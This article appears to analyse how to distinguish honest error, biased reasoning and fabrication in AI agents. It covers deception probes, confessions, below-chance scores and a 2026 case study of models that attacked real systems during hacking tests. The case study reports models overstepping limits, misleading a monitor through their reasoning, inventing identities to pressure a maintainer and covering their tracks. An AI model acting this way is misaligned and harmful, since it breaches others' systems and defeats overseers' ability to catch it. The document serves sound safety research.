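Studies of real use usually count only the errors that make an agent's work look better than it is. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of 4,788 transcripts from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 from Transluce's own use. To tell bias from carelessness, a researcher would also need to count how often agents reported finished work as unfinished.

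### Test 4: change the stated premise

When an agent justifies an action with a false premise, the investigator can correct the premise and run the agent again from the same point. Take the agent that deleted a folder of backups because "these are temporary files". If it leaves the folder alone once the prompt says that the files are the only backups, the false premise probably drove the deletion. If it deletes the folder anyway and gives a new reason, such as that the backups are out of date, the original reason was probably a rationalisation. The new reason may sound just as good, since traces in earlier experiments gave reasons for choices that researchers had imposed.

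An honest agent may still have a second, independent reason for the same action, so the investigator should remove the stated reasons one at a time and then all together. A correction such as "These are the only backups" changes a fact, but it may also suggest that the operator is worried about deletion, and a dishonest agent would respond to that too. As a control, the investigator can add an equally cautious sentence about something irrelevant, such as a different folder.

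A model that doesn't believe the correction may also act on its old premise in good faith, so the investigator should ask it what the folder contains before it acts.

### Test 5: confront the model with contrary evidence

An agent that has made an honest error should correct its report when it sees the failed test in the log. A biased reasoner is more likely to explain the failure away. A fabricator may change its story only as much as needed to fit what the investigator has revealed.

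Studies of police interviews show that it matters when the interviewer reveals the evidence. In 2006, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had police trainees interview students, some of whom had committed a staged theft. Half of the trainees had learned to hold back the evidence until they had a full account, and then compare the two. They judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the other trainees. Guilty suspects tend to deny things the evidence can prove when they don't know what evidence the interviewer has.

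To apply this to an agent, the investigator keeps an independent copy of the log and first asks the agent which tests it ran and what each returned. An agent that misread one line should describe the rest accurately, but one covering up a failure may also leave out the steps that led to it, such as a second attempt at the same test.

A model's reaction to the revelation is harder to interpret than a person's. Many models readily agree with a user who corrects them, so "You're right, I knew it had failed" is poor evidence of what the model knew earlier. A refusal to admit a failure can also have a trivial cause, such as formatting. Feng and colleagues found that inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more common and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer had failed verification did not make admissions more consistent.

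### Test 6: look for scores below chance

Someone who knows nothing should get about half of a set of two-way choices right. A much lower score means that something is steering them away from the right answers. Psychologists use this to detect faked memory loss. In the Test of Memory Malingering, for example, people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. The probability of 18 or fewer right answers by guessing is

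P(X ≤ 18) = Σ C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰, for k from 0 to 18, which is about 0.03.

With four options per question, guessing gives an average score of 12.5 out of 50, and a score of six or lower about 2% of the time. The threshold has to be stricter when an investigator tests many models. If 30 models all guessed on the two-way version, there would be a 63% chance that at least one scored 18 or lower.

A popular misconception can also push a score below chance. A model that sincerely applies a false rule will wrongly answer almost every question that depends on that rule. The test is therefore much more informative when it uses questions that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting and lists the options in random order.

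A score near chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because a model can get some questions right on purpose or answer at random. Comparing its scores across conditions may still expose the deliberate failure. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly at mathematics only when the questions were in English, so asking the same questions in French would reveal the gap.

### Probes for deception

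A probe could avoid some of these problems by reading the model's internal activity. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They cut each statement short ("The blue whale is the...") so that the probe would learn the intention and not the fact. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73% after they corrected it.

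Even if the probe catches 73% of deceptive answers, most of its alarms would be false if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, the probe would flag 73 of them and 1% of the others, or 999, so about 7% of its alarms would be real.

It also works much better on some lies than on others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained this kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.69. The probe reached 0.98 on a game where the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.37 on MASK's known facts, which means it usually scored lies as more honest than truthful answers. Training with an instruction about lying under pressure raised the MASK figure to 0.70. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers made those choices after seeing the results. A single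 probe chosen in advance averaged 0.72.

Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, showed the same weakness. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, and detectors that work on one type often fail on another. They do worst when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

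Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models were prompted to tell with lies that models were trained to tell. The trained models stated their hidden belief in the reasoning trace but contradicted it in the answer. The table shows median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Lies requested in the prompt | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
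| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the trace scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That figure is inflated because the researchers kept only training examples whose traces revealed the belief. All the detectors did better on more capable models, but that comparison used only lies the models were asked to tell.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what probes respond to. They had Llama 3.3 70B adopt personas such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist, and checked whether eight earlier probes and a new one could separate its false answers from its usual true ones. In one condition, the true answers came from the normal assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In another, both the true and false answers followed the persona prompt. In a third test, they asked a question such as 7 + 6, required the answer in square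 brackets, and offered "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The table gives AUROC for four of the earlier probes and the new one.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Right answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-played honesty and deceit | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
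| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, trained on instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column suggests that the earlier probes partly detect disobedience. They could therefore classify an agent as honest when it follows its instructions but makes a false report. The new probe does much better, but its designers chose the training data to remove these particular confusions. Other confusions probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for confusions yet scored 0.17 under the persona prompts.

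*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results: a probe trained on lies in English detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.00, and probes also transferred between model families. However, the lies came from role-play or a bluffing game, and other probes also detect these kinds of lies well.

These results don't show how the probes would score an honest error. Von Klinski's team kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, and Cooney's team did the same for requested lies. The model therefore had reason to reject most of the false statements in these tests. An operator who wants to separate mistakes from lies needs a test set that also contains false statements the model believes.

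Sets of labelled examples are hard to build. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because each candidate may be a habit, role-play or a belief that the prompt changed. Labelling examples from the reasoning trace helps when a model writes down its plan, but any unwritten deception is then labelled honest. METR's dataset also has few natural examples, and its prompted ones are often obvious.

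### Confessions

Another approach is to train models to report their own misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this in 2025. The model gives its normal answer and then a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how good the answer was, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault. OpenAI reported that, across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the average chance that a model misbehaved and did not confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean that models confessed to 95.6% of their misconduct.

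A confession can reveal a lie or a shortcut only if the model represents it as one. A model that sincerely mistook the backups for temporary files has nothing to confess, so silence could mean either an honest error or a successful cover-up.

Models can also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model with no hidden goal. When asked, it confessed to a specific and sinister one, and the details depended largely on the question. In the main experiment, on 14 models with implanted quirks, confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. An investigator should therefore ask a model known to be innocent the same questions, and give weight only to details that the log can confirm.

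### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues found that resampling the answer, rewording the dilemma or adding random noise to the model's internal activity changed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. They conclude that honesty is a more stable state for these models. If so, an investigator might treat instability as a sign of deception.

Much of the resampling result arises because honest answers were more common. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive recommendations on 100 dilemmas, and then answers each one again. Both rounds are random draws from the same model, so on average as many answers change from deceptive to honest as the other way round. If eight change in each direction, 40% of the deceptive answers flip but only 10% of the honest ones. Any minority answer would look unstable by this measure, whether or not it was deceptive.

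Other results in the paper are less affected. The researchers blended the internal activity behind pairs of answers that made the same recommendation, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation stayed the same at every stage of the blend for all the honest pairs and 84% of the deceptive ones. In Qwen3 4B, it stayed the same for every pair, and a small difference between honest and deceptive pairs appeared only after the researchers added noise.

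The study measured what models advise a user to do, which may differ from what they do themselves. It also has no category for honest mistakes. These can be stable or unstable too, so stability alone can't show whether a falsehood is an honest mistake.

### Can models hide their reasoning?

A trace with no sign of a plan to deceive is better evidence of honesty if the model couldn't have hidden one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measured how well models control their traces by giving them instructions for the trace, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across thirteen models. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided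 the word "chromosome" only 5% of the time when told not to use it in its reasoning about a genetics problem.

Larger models and models that knew a monitor was watching had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. These results make deliberate concealment in the trace less likely for the models OpenAI tested, which predate the current generation. OpenAI also notes that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for a model hiding its own plan.

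A model that can't censor its reasoning trace may still leave its reasons out of it. In Yuan and colleagues' study, Gemini couldn't predict about half of the deceptive recommendations from the traces that preceded them. Biased reasoning looks like ordinary reasoning, so it doesn't need to be hidden.

### Reading the results together

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. These are tendencies, and any single result can have another cause.

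| Test | Honest error | Biased reasoning | Indifference to truth | Strategic fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral question | Same false answer | Often the right answer | No settled answer | Right answer |
| 2. New incentive or audience | No change | Follows the incentive | Follows the expected style | Follows the payoff and the risk of detection |
| 3. Direction of errors | Both sides, unless a default favours one | Convenient side | Whichever side sounds usual | Convenient side |
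| 4. Corrected premise | Action changes | Same action, new reason | Little change | Same action, new cover story |
| 5. Contrary evidence | Corrects the report | Explains it away | Agrees with the last speaker | Admits only what the evidence proves |
| 6. Forced choice | Near or above chance, unless a misconception applies | Lower where the truth is inconvenient | Near chance | Sometimes below chance |

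Likelihood ratios can combine the results, as in the Capgras example. Each ratio here compares an explanation with honest error. The numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose an investigator begins with odds of 16 to 3 to 1 for honest error, biased reasoning and fabrication (80%, 15% and 5%), leaving out indifference for simplicity. Four tests of the agent that reported "All tests passed" give these results.

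| Result | Biased reasoning against honest error | Fabrication against honest error |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh instance finds the failure in the log | 2 | 3 |
| False reports become rarer when approval isn't at stake | 4 | 4 |
| Nearly all errors are convenient | 2 | 2 |
| The agent corrects its report when shown the log | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 8 | 12 |

1. Honest error keeps its weight of 16.
2. Biased reasoning has a weight of 3 × 8 = 24.
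3. Fabrication has a weight of 1 × 12 = 12.
4. The total is 52, so the probabilities are 31%, 46% and 23%.

Biased reasoning comes out as the most likely explanation. The evidence favours fabrication over honest error by 12 to 1, but fabrication is still the less likely of the two because it was so much less likely before the evidence was considered.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent under each explanation, and two of these results probably aren't independent of each other. The same cause may make false reports rarer when approval isn't at stake and make the errors convenient. If the direction of the errors adds no information once the effect of the incentive is known, its ratio should be 1. The weights then become 16, 12 and 6, and the probabilities 47%, 35% and 18%. Honest error is now the most likely explanation, so counting the same evidence twice would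 have changed the conclusion.

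## A case from 2026: a model that called the real internet a simulation

Researchers have tried most of the tests above on a real case. On 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. In its reasoning trace, one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this for a sincere and arguably reasonable mistake, but withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment published in September.

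### The instructions and the facts

All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

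In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts then turned up no others as serious. The four models drew different conclusions from what they found.

| Model | What it reached | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The public internet, including a registry of Python software | The internet was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Strangers' systems near its target, which had shut down | The internet was a sealed replica; much later, that one company was real |
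| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A stranger's machine, after it had made its own target unreachable | The machine belonged to the exercise |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the registry, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the others. Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

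### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation, and the prompts had told them so. Anthropic added that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a target's realism isn't clear evidence that it lies outside the exercise.

That first account already contained a reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, which were genuine, and the system clock showed 2026, which was correct.

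By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. For the longer assessment, its researchers questioned the models at many points in the transcripts, reran them with edited evidence and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the models had been reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The researchers were most worried about Mythos 5.

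### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

The researchers showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding text. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment for only three of its actions, or about 1%. It didn't raise the question for 27% of its actions, and for 72% it described the result as part of the simulation. For example, when automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

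The comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh instances had to answer the question, while the original model commented only spontaneously. The original model's prompt also said there was no internet access, which gave it a good reason to doubt that anything was real. The fresh instances didn't see that statement. Still, enough contrary evidence should eventually outweigh even a very good reason, and this run had more than 1,800 actions. A single excellent simulation could have explained many of the results, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in one.

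Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of yes answers fell sharply after the model settled on its plan.

| Point in the run | Answers that admitted possible real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to the plan (about action 70) | 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | About 60% |
| About action 250 | About 15% |
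| After the first summary (about action 870), through publication of the package (about action 1,400) | Near 0% |
| After the second summary (about action 1,690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

The summaries in the table come from compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a shorter account so the model can keep working. The model's answers jumped after the second summary even though its weights hadn't changed, so something in the text it had been working from must have been holding the answers near zero.

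The model also admitted possible harm more often when asked for a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers) than when asked an ordinary question (13%). A model that simply believed it was in a simulation should answer both the same way. However, the word "private" may invite speculation, and nearly three quarters of the private answers still admitted no possible harm. A related comparison gave even weaker evidence, as admissions were slightly rarer right after dangerous actions than after others (13% against 17%).

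When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, and called the first figure a "lazy hedge". A follow-up question can change what a model takes to be true, so Anthropic goes too far in arguing that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of belief. Still, the model had received no new evidence, and its new answer let it continue.

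(Language models graded most of these answers. Anthropic therefore trusts the comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.)

### What changed its actions

To test whether the belief in a simulation was driving the attack, Anthropic tried to weaken that belief by adding signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate details, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

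The added signs had less effect on what the model said about harm. It acknowledged possible real-world impact in 17% of reruns with the signs and 10% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

An unambiguous statement worked much better. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never used its original route to publish the package, but in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So the premise did affect the model's actions, but only when the text left almost no room to doubt that the system was real.

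The researchers then tried a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest thing in its input. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the research model. The effect resembles the early commitment described above.

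These reruns kept the original transcript up to the chosen point, so some of the persistence may come from earlier actions in the model's input. They can't show how often Mythos 5 would go wrong from a fresh start.

### Readings of its internal activity

Anthropic used two tools to check whether the model's statements matched its internal activity. The template lens compares the activity at one point with the average activity before a given word in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder turns the activity into a paragraph describing it.

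The template lens showed activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The sentences themselves contained no hedging. The autoencoder produced a description of something real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated. For example, where the model had written about a simulated payment page, the description mentioned a real one.

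The autoencoder also described 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers (4%) as rationalisations, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may only describe the text, because the model was likely to continue and was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

The researchers call this evidence inconclusive on its own. The autoencoder can generate false statements, and the template lens only scores one word at a time. The autoencoder's 19% figure also lacks a matched control like the one for the template lens, so it's hard to know how often the autoencoder would mention reality anyway. The results are consistent with the model having doubts it didn't write down, but a noisy tool applied to a transcript about real websites could also produce them.

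### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether its target was a real company, but also answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the exercise network could reach the company's system. In reruns, its reasoning included questions about who owned the system or who had given permission only 1.5% of the time.

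Anthropic then edited the evidence about reality and the evidence about permission separately.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

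Opus 4.7 already accepted everything in the registration record, and seeing it hardly changed the model's behaviour. A notice contradicting its belief that it had permission had a large effect. This is what one would expect if that belief was sincere and was driving the attack. But the notice was also a prohibition, so the model may have stopped partly because it obeys prohibitions, not only because it had learned that its premise was false. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

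The research model took the question of reality more seriously, spending roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. Some of what it found did point to a simulation, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. It judged 31% of the evidence from this period to be real, compared with 66% for fresh instances. In 75% of replays of the same period, it concluded that it was in a simulation.

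When told that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against it, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer. It conceded the bias fully in 60% of answers and changed its conclusion in 28%. The question was leading, and models often agree with criticism, so these figures are weak evidence of what the model recognized at the time. The contrast with Mythos 5 is more informative, because Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers about its own run.

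In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised a real company. In reruns from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which suggests the original stop was lucky. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances weren't independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Replacing the company's name with a fictional one reduced the ten-action rate to 0%, and starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised it to 100%.

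When the research model's instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that the lack of such an option contributed to the incident.

### A monitor misled by the reasoning

Anthropic ran the transcripts through one of its own monitors, which reviews completed work using Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions and a second filter. When the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor had accepted the claim that the targets were simulated and therefore treated the actions as permissible.

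The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it in its trace. Given only the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because they don't make the harm obvious. The monitor also flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack.

Removing the reasoning everywhere would therefore have exposed one incident and hidden another. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, as suggested earlier for judges, would have caught both. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the version without reasoning, so it is unclear how many false alarms this would add. In a legitimate hacking exercise, a monitor given only the attacks might flag a lot of permitted work.

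Other safeguards depended less on the model's account of its situation. A classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions before they run would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the models reached the internet. These classifiers would have ended the attacks without detecting the mistake, because they flag hacking whether or not it is part of an exercise.

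The outlet btw.media criticised the focus on what the models believed. It argued that Anthropic should restart such tests only when network limits and monitoring keep a model away from unauthorised systems, whether or not the model can tell they are real. Anthropic also thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The criticism is right about containment, but the models' beliefs still matter wherever an agent needs access to real systems to do its job.

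### The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI had an incident in the same month. Unlike Anthropic, it had given the models internet access on purpose, and its system prompt did not say they were offline. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In August, AISI could not yet tell when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world.

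Two assessments followed on 23 October, one of them Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The invented identities were plainly a deception of the maintainer, but they don't show whether Mythos 5 was also insincere when it wrote that the maintainer was fictional. A model that believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise might use the same trick.

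The other assessment, AISI's own *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started from the summary that compaction had produced during the run. That summary called the people "personas", so the model resumed work with the false premise already written down. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the people were real and outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and, separately, asked it about the consequences of an attack.

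With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line always stopped the model from taking its original route. The difference may be due to where the text appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, just before the model decided, whereas AISI put its clarifications in a long summary that also contained a plan of attack. The scope reminders had likewise lost much of their effect after a few turns. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by moving the same sentence between the two places.

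Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers to this question. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued circularly that the person it was planning to attack had to be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable. In 12%, it again treated the year 2026 as a sign that the situation was fake.

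Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than the other models did. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, their term for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and most invalid arguments were always likely to favour the wrong answer. A better test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it could finish only if it concluded that a system was real.

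The results over time are harder to explain as an honest mistake. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. Another model, which saw only the tool calls and results, judged that the new evidence counted against any link with the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in one.

The problem extended beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

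### Honest error, bias or fabrication

| Model | For honest error | For biased reasoning | For fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The prompt described a simulation; an unambiguous statement closed the original route | Fresh instances read the evidence differently; actions barely responded to signs of reality | More admissions in private; weak signals in internal activity |
| Research model | It tested its belief and stopped on recognising a real company | It read evidence for reality more sceptically than fresh instances did | Very little |
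| Opus 4.7 | It attacked far less when told that access was not permitted | It assumed permission that suited the task and rarely questioned it | Very little |

Biased reasoning is the best explanation for Mythos 5's behavior. An honest error explains how the belief began, but not why the model set aside so much evidence or why its actions hardly changed when it wrote that the target might be real. Indifference to the truth may also have contributed. In five places the model wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, although none of these steps was itself harmful.

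The case for fabrication is weaker. Anthropic found no sign in the trace that the model knew it was being misleading, and found no attempt to hide what it had done in Anthropic's own four incidents. The best evidence for fabrication is the higher rate of admissions in private, but that has other explanations. In AISI's incident, the model did cover its tracks by editing its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code. This shows that it was willing to deceive the people it was attacking, but not whether it thought they were real.

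The research model comes closer to an honest mistake, since it looked for evidence and changed course once the evidence was clear to it, but it still weighed that evidence unevenly. Opus 4.7 probably believed it had permission. Its main fault was carelessness, because it conceded that it had no permission after being asked just once where the permission came from.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that trained the models or from the institute whose test went wrong, so an outside check would be valuable. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. When AISI published its October report, it was also sharing its transcripts with METR.

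### What reduced biased reasoning in later models

Tests before release had given little warning. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

After the incidents, Anthropic built 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, ran each five times and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Most older models scored between 4.5 and 6, but the earlier Mythos Preview had averaged about 2.4, so scores did not fall steadily.

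The clearest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment that trained two versions from the same point partway through Mythos 5's training, when the average score was about 5.2. The score fell to about 4.1 in the version that became Mythos 5, and to about 2.8 in the other, which trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In one such task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle.

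Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but didn't use them to train the final model. It suspected they made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour.

Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes and didn't become more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it directly. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying its surroundings were simulated. It was right about the surroundings, because the websites in those tasks were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.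 If so, the mistake may have started as a learned default, and the model's drive to complete the task may then have led it to discount contrary evidence.

Later models also behaved better in simulated versions of the incidents. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Some other models did better still, including Opus 4.7 at 22% and Sonnet 5 at 12%. In every run where a model did serious harm, it had described at least part of its surroundings as fake, which was correct because these tests were simulated.

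Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger difference across 100 other scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its traces. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over the cause, in which Anthropic credits better training and AISI points to awareness of the test. AISI is more cautious than that and says its data can't separate the two explanations.

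Anthropic's training experiment is some evidence of a real improvement, because it compared versions of one model on the same scenarios. It would be more convincing with a measure of how often each version suspected a test. Outside checks before release have also been limited. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it included the model in its October experiments.
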